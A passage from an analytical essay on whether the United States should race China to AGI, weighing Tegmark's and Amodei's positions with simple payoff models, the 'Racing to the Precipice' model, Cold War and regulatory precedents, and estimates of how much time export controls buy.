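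A small calculation shows when this is true. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody in the debate proposed them. Suppose the United States puts these values on four outcomes:

- its own AGI, under control: 1
- mutual restraint: s = 0.9
- a world led by China, with AGI under control: c = 0.2
- loss of control: 0

Let q be the chance that China races if the United States refrains. Let d be the risk of losing control if the United States races, and e the risk if only China does. To keep things simple, assume that the United States always wins if it races. Racing is then worth 1 − d, and it is the better choice when

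1 − d > q(1 − e)c + (1 − q)s

If d and e are both 0.5, racing is worth 0.5 and refraining is worth 0.9 − 0.8q. The two are equal when q is 0.5, so the United States should race if it thinks China more likely than not to do so. Other risks give other thresholds:

| Risk if the US races (d) | Risk if only China races (e) | Racing is better when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
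| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | never |
| 1 | 1 | never |

If d is below 0.1, the United States would race even if it were certain that China would hold back. Even at a 90% risk of catastrophe, racing is the better choice for a government that is more than 91% sure China will race. Tegmark's conclusion therefore holds only if loss of control is nearly certain or China is unlikely to race.

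The fifth row shows one other way Tegmark could argue against racing. If a race between two countries is much more dangerous than a Chinese project with no rival, racing can be wrong even when China is certain to go ahead. Tegmark does claim that both sides would cut corners in a race. But he would also have to believe that China alone would be fairly careful, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody knows how to control AGI.

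The table may also explain how Amodei and Tegmark can both be reasoning correctly. If Amodei's 25% chance of things going really badly is roughly his figure for d and e, he only needs to think there is a 20% chance that China would race. But people can also pick numbers to suit a conclusion. *China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong post, grants that somewhat careful choices of numbers can make racing look justified if no coordination is possible, but calls the argument sloppy. It complains that people who reason this way show no regret and don't try hard enough to avoid a race through coordination.

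The value of c deserves as much attention as the risks. In a spreadsheet that Grace published with her essay, two players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. In one of her examples, the best strategy is to go as slowly as possible, even though the rival puts everything into speed and unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, because a safer rival is worth more than a better chance of winning. But this example also assumes that a rival who controls its AGI will nearly always use it well. Somebody who sets c at 0.2 does not believe that, and would see much less benefit in making China's AGI safer.

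### A race that makes itself necessary

Critics of the entente think that Americans help to set q, which this section has so far treated as a fixed fact about China. Suppose that d and e are 0.5 and that q is 0.3 as long as the United States shows restraint. Refraining is then worth 0.66 and racing 0.5. If American leaders announce a plan to win and q rises to 0.7, the value of refraining falls to 0.34. Racing is then the best choice left, and the people who recommended it will feel that events have proved them right, even though the value of the country's best option has fallen from 0.66 to 0.5.

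Tegmark expected the entente to have this effect. Mateusz raised the same worry in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis. A US congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and he thought that following this advice could set off the race it was meant to answer. One reader of Tegmark's essay asked whether there was any reason to think that China would hold back if the West did. If q is already 0.9, advocacy can do little to raise it. The conduct of the two governments is better evidence of q's actual value than any model.

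In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argued that the existence of a race does not prove that racing pays. Grace's example is several cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first. The horses may contain soldiers rather than treasure, even though every city is pulling one in.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers the incentives from the behaviour. It is less help to a government deciding what to do, because q is the chance that China will race, whether its reasons are good or bad. Tegmark thinks that leaders in both countries have not yet understood the payoffs, and he blames a well-funded disinformation campaign. If he is right, they may well keep racing until someone explains the payoffs to them. Grace is hopeful about that. She points out that the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty or enforcement,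 because people know it is bad for them.

### Dictatorship and loss of control

Noosphere89 suspected that Amodei put the risk of doom at 5–25%, and the risk of permanent authoritarian rule at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Nobody else can confirm these guesses, but they show why it matters that lasting authoritarianism requires control of the AI. If the chance of losing control is 25%, the chance of lasting authoritarianism can be at most 75%, and the top of both ranges would leave no chance of a good future.

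The same point limits how far hatred of dictatorship can justify a race, because c is multiplied by 1 − e, the chance that China keeps control of what it builds. With d and e at 0.5 again, if a Chinese-led world is as bad as losing control, so that c is 0, the threshold for q falls only from 0.5 to 0.44. If that world is as far below loss of control as a controlled American AGI is above it, so that c is −1, the threshold is 0.29. With d and e at 0.9 and c still at −1, racing is rational only if q is above 0.8.

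Some commenters also questioned the value of 1 for an American victory. One asked who would have the final say over a superhuman AI in government hands. If it were the president, the United States would stay a democracy only as long as the president wanted it to. Another saw no good reason to think an American AGI would be better for people far from both countries, since American bombs were more likely to reach them than Chinese ones. A third preferred American control, arguing that a government accountable to voters would share the benefits more widely, but admitted that this needed far more analysis.

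Such doubts change the result a lot. Suppose there is an even chance that a controlled American AGI leads to a domestic dictatorship worth 0.2. Victory is then worth 0.6 rather than 1, and with d and e at 0.5, the threshold for q rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

### If one side will not stop

A commenter called Akash asked Tegmark what would change his mind, and described three worlds:

- **World 1:** governments are not worried enough, and companies race to AGI. Akash called this the status quo.
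- **World 2:** governments become very worried and coordinate.
- **World 3:** governments become very worried, but there is strong evidence that at least one major power refuses to cooperate or is rushing towards AGI.

In the third world, Akash thought the United States could only try to get there before its adversary, which is essentially the entente strategy, or give up and hope the adversary changed course. Akash did not think the evidence in 2024 came close to showing that this was our world, and warned that many people had an incentive to claim it was.

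Tegmark replied that the question rested on a mistake, because he expected each country to hold back out of self-interest, with or without an agreement. This explains why he hopes Akash's third world will never arrive, but he did not say what the United States should do if it did. In the worked example, q is 1 in that world, so racing is better at any risk below certainty unless the race itself adds a great deal of danger.

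Another exchange on the same page shows how easily people mix up two different games. One commenter was sure that both governments would pause if and only if each could confirm that the other had. A second asked why they would need confirmation, since leaders who really believed that building superintelligence would kill them would stop whatever the other side did. The first commenter was describing Grace's 50% game, in which verification matters a great deal, and the second was describing her suicide race, in which it hardly matters.

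One commenter argued that national safety standards would not end the race either, because a government could regulate consumer products strictly and still pursue AGI in secret for its armed forces. The commenter also thought that some leaders would risk losing control rather than let the other side take over.

A government might race to build powerful AI even if it does not intend to use it. A team would create the AI inside a sealed laboratory, measure how dangerous it is, and use the results to decide what treaties and red lines to demand. The commenter who described this reasoning warned that the more dangerous such people believe AGI is, the more they will spend to get a specimen first, unless they are also persuaded that it could escape from the laboratory. Another commenter found this both plausible and disturbing. He thought that people should try to predict what AGI will be like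 while they still have time, and that if laboratories keep testing systems they do not understand, one test will eventually go wrong.

### Why Amodei wants a lead

Amodei answered much of this in February 2025, when Schneider asked how someone who had warned about races could support export controls. Amodei said that if the United States and China are evenly matched, it will be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, because the technology has so much economic and military value. He called it "absolutely correct" that China will jump ahead if the United States slows down, an argument that opponents of American safety laws often make.

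With a two-year lead in AI, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. It could get such a lead by speeding up or by holding the other side back. Amodei expected some acceleration to be necessary, but acknowledged that the more a country relies on it, the less time it has to be careful. Export controls appealed to him because they widen the lead without using up that time. He was far from certain about any of this, and said the plan might be futile.

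Amodei did not expect a treaty to restrain the United States and China, because no law can bind them as it binds American companies. He thought it worth trying to cooperate with China, and guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, but he expected the two countries to race by default. He thought only compelling evidence that AI threatened every country might change this, and told people who wanted a pause that producing this evidence should be their "number one task."

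In the worked example, a lead helps by lowering d. Suppose a close race carries a 70% risk of losing control and six months of safety work reduces it to 50%, while e stays at 0.5. The threshold for q then falls from 0.75 to 0.5. This is a real answer to Tegmark, who treats the chance of solving control in time as more or less fixed. The argument supports export controls better than it supports scaling quickly, since faster development at home uses up the time that a chip advantage is meant to provide.

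The answer depends on how long the lead is and whether the leader uses it to work on safety, both empirical questions. It also depends on how hard AGI is to control. If that takes twenty years of research, a six-month lead will not lower d by much.

Gwern, a blogger widely read on LessWrong, raised a different objection in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. If the United States gets AGI a year or two before China and then simply stands by, China catches up, and having a safe American system does not make the Chinese one safe. A lead protects the world only if the leader uses it to stop others, persuade them, or give them a method of controlling AI that they accept. Amodei told Schneider that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. That helps with the last of these, provided the methods work and Chinese developers want them. To stop or persuade others, the entente strategy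 relies on military superiority and an attractive bargain.

### Formal models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between teams developing AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − E, where E is the enmity between teams. When E is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

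The most relevant result concerns teams that know one another's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety S. To overtake the leader, the second-place team must cut its own safety to just below S − Δ, so it can expect at most S − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects S(1 − E). It will stay behind as long as S − Δ ≤ S(1 − E), or equivalently S ≤ Δ/E. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/E, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

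With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead reduces it to 40%. This is close to what Amodei told Schneider, and shows that his argument is at least coherent. But halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, so a strategy that doubles both America's lead and the hostility between the two countries would not change the chance of disaster. Critics of Amodei's plan, which relies on the lead, mostly worry about the hostility.

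Δ is also the gap between the first team and the second, whatever country they are in. Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, so the leading American company's closest rival is probably another American company. A two-year lead over China would not let the leading company slow down unless a law slowed its American competitors too. A reader of *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the model, suggested adding a government regulator to the model, which would be one way to represent such a law.

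Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In one case, two teams have maximum enmity, and differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as skimping on safety. If neither team knows either team's capability, their formulas give no chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own, the chance is 33%, and if each knows both, it is 42%. Halving the enmity lowers the 42% to 23%. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams and no information, the chance of disaster is 60%.

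Some of the model's assumptions favour Amodei's case. In the model, a team can always make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, which Tegmark denies. The leader has nothing to gain from its lead except safety, whereas a real company or government might use it to get further ahead. The teams also can't agree not to build AI at all, so we can use the model to study how a race might go but not to decide whether to start one.

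*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, is about the decision to start racing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by building regardless of what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that a treaty on superintelligence would be very unstable for roughly this reason. Being a few months behind could mean staying behind permanently, so each side would be tempted to break out of the treaty. Hunter Ash, writing on social media, added that deterrence cannot help, because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building an AGI and "firing" it are the same act. He concluded that a deal would only make sense if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

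The post assigns winning a value of W and doom a value of −D, and assumes that both sides are equally likely to win. If China is going to pause, building alone is worth it for the United States only when the chance of doom is below W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will. The threshold is 50% when doom is as bad as winning is good, as Ash thought. It is 10% when doom is nine times as bad, and Amodei has publicly put the chance of doom at least that high. The formula does not include how bad losing the race would be. Fear of a Chinese victory therefore gives the United States more reason to build if China builds, but no reason to break a pause that China is keeping.

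This is the most useful correction in the later literature, because it shows that an agreement is possible at risks that many AI executives already accept. It does not show that one will happen. A Stag Hunt has a second stable outcome, in which both sides race because each expects the other to, and the author says that the hard part is verification and assurance. Verification seems to conflict with *Racing to the Precipice*, which found that information is dangerous, but a country can let inspectors confirm that it is not training a forbidden system without revealing how quickly it could build one.

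Readers of the post objected to the values it assigned to outcomes. One pointed out that someone who cares about the very long future might think winning is as good as doom is bad, which moves the dividing line back towards 50%. He doubted that politicians think this way, but noted that an ageing leader might hurry for a more personal reason if superintelligence could cure ageing. The post also assumes that whoever finishes first can prevent or defeat every later AI. If a loser's uncontrolled AI could still cause doom, pausing becomes the best choice over a much wider range of risks, which is close to what Tegmark claims.

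In nearly all these models, finishing first brings an enormous prize. Mateusz doubts that it would. He separates four claims that supporters of a race often treat as one: that some AI could give one superpower world dominance, that American dominance would be good, that the United States can build such an AI soon enough, and that trying is its best option even after rivals react. He is most sceptical of the third. A country much more powerful than its opponent often still can't impose its will without unacceptable losses, and China is already far stronger than the countries where the United States has tried. A race might therefore end with two heavily armed rivals and no winner. *Against racing to AGI*, a preprint by Leonard Dung and a co-author, likewise argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain, underestimate the risks and neglect the alternatives.

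If the prize is as large as supporters believe, the models leave out a worse possibility, that China attacks instead of racing or accepting defeat. *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that Mateusz cites, starts from the assumptions that motivate the race: the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and every state knows it. On those assumptions, a country that is about to lose has a reason to attack before its rival finishes, and the reason grows stronger as the rival's lead becomes more convincing.

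## Historical comparisons used by both sides

Katzke and Futerman base their warning of a pre-emptive attack on how rational states ought to behave. People on both sides of the argument over Amodei's plan also appeal to what real governments have done in roughly that position, mostly during the Cold War. Each comparison works only if AI shares a particular feature with the older technology, and often it shares that feature only in part.

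### Which technologies were races

Scott Alexander has both used and attacked the race metaphor. As Grace summarised one of his early posts, he worried that slowing AI would mostly hold back the United States and its more careful companies, so that reckless developers elsewhere would get there first. In 2023, on Astral Codex Ten, he questioned whether there was a race to lose. Benz and Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla now matter just as much and every developed country has cars. Computers developed through many small steps from Charles Babbage to Steve Jobs, and chip manufacturing ended up centred in Taiwan. Alexander thought none of this changed the balance of power, except perhaps briefly when British machines broke the German Enigma code.

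Alexander's exceptions are weapons in wartime, above all the atomic bomb and possibly radar. He calls the bomb a "binary technology" because a country either has it or does not, and there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. Stealth bombers are not binary, since America's enemies still had planes that were only a bit easier to detect. He groups AI with stealth bombers because a country two years behind has a somewhat worse model rather than none. In his view, AI would become binary only in a "hard takeoff", in which a system passes some threshold and then improves itself so fast that a rival six months behind can never catch up.

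Alexander doubted that a takeoff would happen while computing power remained the bottleneck. If one did, he thought developers would have no time to correct the system between versions and would probably lose control of it. In his view, people who call AI an ordinary technology have little reason to fear coming second, and people who expect a takeoff should worry about alignment before they worry about China. His one exception was that if somebody worked out how to align AI, he would want them to finish before developers who didn't care about alignment, though he would rather everyone adopted the solution.

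The history does not fit neatly into Alexander's categories. America's early lead in mass-producing cars mattered in the Second World War, when its army moved by truck and much of the German army still relied on horses, although a richer industrial economy explains both the lead and the trucks. The bomb is also a weaker example of a decisive race than he suggests. Germany surrendered before the first test, and Japan was already losing. The United States then had the world's only atomic bombs for four years, during which the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

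Mateusz points out that the United States did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s to stop the Soviet Union catching up, or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s. He infers that it would probably not use an AI lead that way either, in which case the lead would achieve much less than its supporters hope. He also argues that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima caused the Soviet bomb programme, which is partly right. Soviet scientists had begun work by 1943, helped by spies, but Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority only after Hiroshima.

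The post *In defense of the arms races that end arms races* says that starting an arms race can make sense for a country that would win it now, if a nastier race is inevitable later. The American atomic bomb fits this argument only partly, because winning in 1945 did not prevent the United States from being in a much more dangerous race within a few years.

Defenders of a lead can reasonably reply that owning an atomic bomb does not help a country invent the next weapon, so the nuclear case is a poor test of Amodei's hope that an AI lead would reinforce itself. Nobody has seen an AI lead reinforce itself between countries. One question still at issue in RAND's collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), is whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance at all or mainly put destructive abilities within more people's reach.

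### Atoms for Peace

Amodei compares the carrot in his plan to Atoms for Peace, a programme that President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it never became the large fuel bank he had described. Instead, the United States made agreements directly with dozens of countries, which promised to use its help peacefully. It supplied research reactors and enriched uranium, published much research that had been secret, and trained foreign scientists.

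Atoms for Peace led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors became the basis for enforcing the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and kept access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or more countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine have it. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Atoms for Peace, because American alliances and pressure also persuaded several countries to stop pursuing nuclear weapons.

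Sharing civilian nuclear technology also spread the knowledge needed for weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India took plutonium from that reactor for its first nuclear test in 1974. Pakistan and South Africa had American research reactors on which their scientists could learn, and both countries later built bombs by other routes.

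The Atoms for Peace offer did not win over the main rival, the Soviet Union, which is the most awkward part of the comparison for Amodei. The Soviets responded by providing reactors and training to their own friends. The American stockpile grew from a little over 1,000 warheads to more than 18,000 over Eisenhower's presidency, so the offer accompanied an arms race and did not end it. The United States also did not ask recipients to support democracy, and they included the Shah's Iran and apartheid South Africa.

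The comparison depends on being able to share the benefits without the danger. Access to AI is easier to control than a reactor, because a company can let foreigners use a model over the internet without giving them the model itself, and can cut off anyone who misuses it. Nobody could easily take a reactor back from India. But AI's benefits are harder to separate from its dangers, because the same general model that helps to design a drug may help to design a weapon. Amodei's 2026 proposal to share chips freely among coalition members is closer to supplying reactors than to offering access over the internet.

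### Whether 1991 could happen again

The Soviet Union collapsed without a war between the superpowers, which is presumably why the example of 1991 appeals to Amodei. Western pressure contributed to the collapse. The United States and its allies could spend far more on weapons and had restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc since 1949. But Soviet leaders did not respond to the coalition's superiority by accepting its terms. Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reform a failing economy and opened up the political system, and he mostly declined to use force when Eastern Europe broke away. The Soviet republics, including Russia, then left as well.

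The Soviet Union's peaceful collapse in 1991 required a leader who would rather lose an empire than fight for it, and a population able to organise against the government. Powerful AI may remove the second condition. Amodei argues that autocrats are limited today because they need people to carry out their orders, and that AI could make a repressive government extremely difficult to overthrow. If he is right, a dictatorship with even second-rate AI might survive a crisis that would have brought down the Soviet Union. This supports his argument for withholding chips, but it makes 1991 a poor guide to how a rival that already has capable AI would fall. China's Communist Party has also studied the Soviet collapse closely to avoid repeating it.

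The history of 1991 does not support the word "eternal" in Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", because the advantage democracies gained then did not last. He says in the same essay that the final triumph of liberal democracy "hasn't happened yet", and that American policymakers were wrong to think trade would make China freer, but he hopes an AI advantage would last. In 1991, the losing side also kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the winners. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. A government considering giving up its own AI programme for a share of the coalition's benefits would probably remember what happened to Ukraine.

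### Chips and North Korea

In January 2026 Amodei made a much harsher nuclear comparison. President Trump had decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Amodei said at Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In his essay that month, he extended the comparison to a seller who boasts that Boeing made the missile casings, mocking the argument that America wins when other countries build on its technology.

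North Korea built its nuclear weapons rather than buying them. It received a research reactor from the Soviet Union in the 1960s, later made plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, and got help with enrichment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It tested its first bomb in 2006. A closer nuclear equivalent of an AI chip would be a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. Centrifuges have civilian uses, a weapons programme needs a great many of them, and the buyer still has to know how to use them. This version of the comparison still supports export controls, since governments restrict centrifuge parts for these reasons. It also suggests that controls are more likely to delay a determined country than to stop it.

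China already has nuclear weapons and a large AI industry. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reported that the H200 was more than two years old and that Nvidia kept its better Blackwell chips for the United States and its allies. It also reported Nvidia's argument that China would make its own chips if it could not buy American ones. Amodei replied that America was many years ahead in making chips, and that the heads of Chinese AI companies blamed the embargo for holding them back. In his essay he wrote that powerful AI would very likely arrive before China could make the best chips in quantity.

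The nuclear comparison depends on a forecast of how soon AI will become decisive. If that happens within a few years, selling China chips, the scarce ingredient, could be a terrible mistake; otherwise, the chips are valuable industrial equipment that will soon be out of date. In June 2026, Amodei thought AI had not yet reached the nuclear stage.

### Agreements between enemies

Critics of a race can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons while each was ready to destroy the other. One of the best examples is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles within four years. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

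Anthropic has also cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify agreements about complex technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But the company added that such arrangements took decades of building equipment and trust, and that "We don't have that long." The same article calls the history of arms control an inadequate model. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building a missile that it banned.

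A supporter of the entente could also cite the 1987 treaty. The Soviet Union agreed to it only after the United States had put new missiles in Western Europe, which looks like pressure followed by a bargain. A critic would answer that the bargain treated both sides alike and came after Gorbachev had decided he wanted better relations.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think that any agreement with China on AI would fail. They write that China's leaders want arms control because American companies would obey the rules and Chinese ones would not, and they compare this with German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. Germany did cheat, secretly training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union in the 1920s. But the victors had imposed Versailles on Germany, and they lacked the will to act on the many violations they knew about. Versailles resembles the later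 stages of the entente strategy, in which a superior coalition sets the terms, at least as much as it resembles a treaty between equals.

Sceptics have a better example in the treaties against biological weapons. Amodei doubts most international cooperation on AI, but in January 2026 he cited these treaties as a hopeful precedent for limiting AI's help with such weapons, since "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Amodei's reasoning may still hold for terrorists, whom every government fears, but the shared danger did not stop a state from developing the weapons itself.

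AI differs from missiles most in verification. In an analysis published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg argue that both governments make a "category error" when they treat AI as a kind of weapon that inspectors can count and cap. AI is a general-purpose capability, they say, and the real competition is over its inputs. They are right that a photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and that a finished model fits on equipment small enough to hide. But inputs can be counted. Export controls already rest on the assumption that governments can track large numbers of advanced chips, and an agreement could use the same bottleneck in chip supply. This would work best for the biggest training runs and less well as smaller ones become dangerous.

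The critics' historical examples also depend on both sides feeling the danger. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their capitals and banned nuclear tests above ground. There has been no scare on that scale over losing control of AI. The LessWrong page *AI arms race* also says that the benefits of advanced AI might go to whoever builds it while the risks fall on everyone, which gives each developer a reason to sacrifice safety for speed. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought agreement was the only way to win, but said that treaty-making on nuclear weapons and the climate had been "failing miserably".

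Washington and Beijing have one relevant understanding, that humans rather than AI should control nuclear weapons. Mateusz mentions it as good fortune. Neither government had to give up anything it wanted or accept inspections, so the understanding is weak evidence about a pause in AI development. The two governments' talks in 2026 are a more direct test.

### Drugs and aircraft

Tegmark prefers the precedent of safety rules for drugs and aircraft, which began as domestic rules. He notes that regulators harmonised them later, partly because this made it easier to export. The history broadly supports him. Regulators from the United States, Europe and Japan began to align their requirements for new drugs in 1990, and China's regulator joined them in 2017. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China grounded the model before the United States did, although no treaty required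 it to. Waiting would have put its own passengers at risk.

The process was slow, however, and people died along the way. In 1938, Congress began requiring evidence that new drugs were safe, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 Americans. It tightened the law in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Tegmark cites the limit for jet engines, a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, as a model for AGI. Engineers can estimate that rate because they run engines until they break and investigate every accident, but nobody could collect the same statistics on AI takeovers.

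An unsafe drug also gives a country no power over its neighbours. No government feared that a rival with looser rules on medicines would conquer it, whereas the defenders' main reason for hurrying AI development is the fear of conquest by a rival. Tegmark would say that uncontrollable AGI offers no such power either. That dispute depends on the payoff argument, which the history of the Food and Drug Administration cannot settle. The drug precedent fits ordinary AI products well, which may be why Amodei now uses it too.

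### What a few cases can establish

People chose these cases because they supported an argument, so they are not a fair sample. Several, such as the 1987 treaty and the American nuclear monopoly, can support either side. Most of the cases also involve nuclear weapons and the same two superpowers, so there are fewer independent examples than there appear to be. A single fact about that rivalry, such as the caution of particular leaders, may explain how many of them turned out.

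Any record of dangers that humanity has survived is also subject to survivorship bias. At the end of his January essay, Amodei wrote that people have a way of finding the strength they need "seemingly at the last minute". They have so far, but if they had failed badly enough during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, nobody would be alive to record the failure.

A single historical case can disprove a claim that something never happens or always does. Inspections under the 1987 INF Treaty showed that hostile powers can verify an agreement. The Soviet germ-weapons programme showed that signing a treaty does not ensure compliance, and the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 showed that the sole owner of a terrible weapon cannot automatically dictate to everyone else. None of these cases shows how likely China would be to hold back if the United States did, or how likely an American lead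 would be to last.

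## Measurements of the American lead

Chip counts and model tests can roughly measure how far ahead America is in AI. For export controls to do what Amodei wants, they have to keep large numbers of chips out of China, and the shortage has to delay Chinese models by long enough to matter. By late 2026, there was much better evidence for the first than for the second.

### Whether DeepSeek was on trend

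Amodei based his claim that DeepSeek had only followed an existing trend on a comparison between its V3 model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote. If costs fall fourfold a year, as he estimated, a model as good as Sonnet should have become 3 to 4 times cheaper in that time. He also put V3 a factor of two behind Sonnet, so matching V3 should cost half as much as matching Sonnet. Together, these estimates imply that V3 should cost 6 to 8 times less than Sonnet, and Amodei used 8.

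DeepSeek's actual saving was probably smaller than Amodei's calculation predicted. If the "few $10M's" that Sonnet cost means $20 million to $40 million, Sonnet cost 3 to 7 times as much as the $6 million DeepSeek reported. Amodei's calculation slightly favours his own case, because DeepSeek trained V3 only 7 to 10 months after Anthropic trained Sonnet, which left less time for costs to fall. Correcting for this lowers the expected cost reduction to between 4.5 and 6.3 times, which still puts DeepSeek roughly on trend.

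The fourfold rate is the least certain input. In 2020, Amodei's team measured a rate of only 1.68x a year, counting better algorithms alone. At that rate, V3 should have cost about a third as much, which would put DeepSeek a little ahead of the trend. Prices suggest a faster rate of roughly sixfold a year, since Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost every test and cost about a tenth as much to use.

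Some Chinese engineers accepted this part of the argument. One, whose rebuttal appears in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, wrote that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached DeepSeek's level by then. But the engineer drew the opposite conclusion about policy, arguing that export controls can delay Chinese AI but that China will eventually get around them through supply chains and its own hardware.

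DeepSeek's success is weak evidence for either side, because the company was working at a scale that the controls were never meant to prevent. Its reported 50,000 Hopper chips were at most a twentieth of the "millions" that Amodei thought powerful AI would need. They were also a mixture of Hopper models. The United States had banned the H100 from the start, so any H100s must have been smuggled, but it had allowed the H800 until October 2023 and still allowed the weaker H20. Amodei saw the mixture as a sign that the controls were working, since a company with free access would have bought only H100s. He expected the gap to grow much wider with the next generation of data centres.

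### How much time a chip advantage buys

Scott Alexander estimated in November 2025 that America had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. One can check this conversion with Amodei's figures. If the best American model uses A times as much computing power as the best Chinese one, and the effective power of Chinese training runs grows by a factor of g each year, China will match today's American model after ln A / ln g years.

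If Chinese companies keep their training budgets flat and benefit only from falling costs, g is 4. But Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that spending on models was growing about tenfold a year, on top of the fourfold fall in costs. If Chinese companies could match that growth in spending, g would be 40.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead if Chinese budgets stay flat | Lead if they grow tenfold a year |
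|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 months | 2 months |
| 10x | 20 months | 7 months |
| 31x | 30 months | 11 months |

This crude model assumes that both countries find efficiency improvements equally fast and devote the same share of their chips to training. Still, it shows why people can agree about the gap in chips but disagree about the length of the lead. Alexander's estimate of one to two years is reasonable if China's computing power is barely growing, but too long if it is growing quickly. Controls that stop this growth matter much more for the lead than a large gap at any one moment.

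Alexander used the tenfold figure to estimate how much safety laws would reduce the American lead. The bills he considered, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly require large companies to publish safety policies and test for catastrophic abilities. He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, at $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a big company. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would be about a thousandth of the total. People who worked at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise this to about 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. Together, these would shrink a 10x advantage to about 9.8x, a loss of two to five days by the table's measure.

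The calculation is persuasive about those bills, but it does not cover a law that makes a company wait. If the government blocks a model for six months, the lead could shrink by up to six months, however little the testing costs. Alexander acknowledged that his estimate might be ten times too low and that there might be ten such rules, which together could change the outcome of a close race. Ten rules that each add 10% would cut the advantage from 10x to less than 4x. He also thought that some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tags that reveal a chip's location would help catch smugglers.

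Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thought other policies mattered far more to the American lead. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of the computing power that each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if America sold China advanced chips, it would add about twice as much. The office responsible for stopping the smuggling had around $50 million a year to spend on it.

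### Chips in 2026

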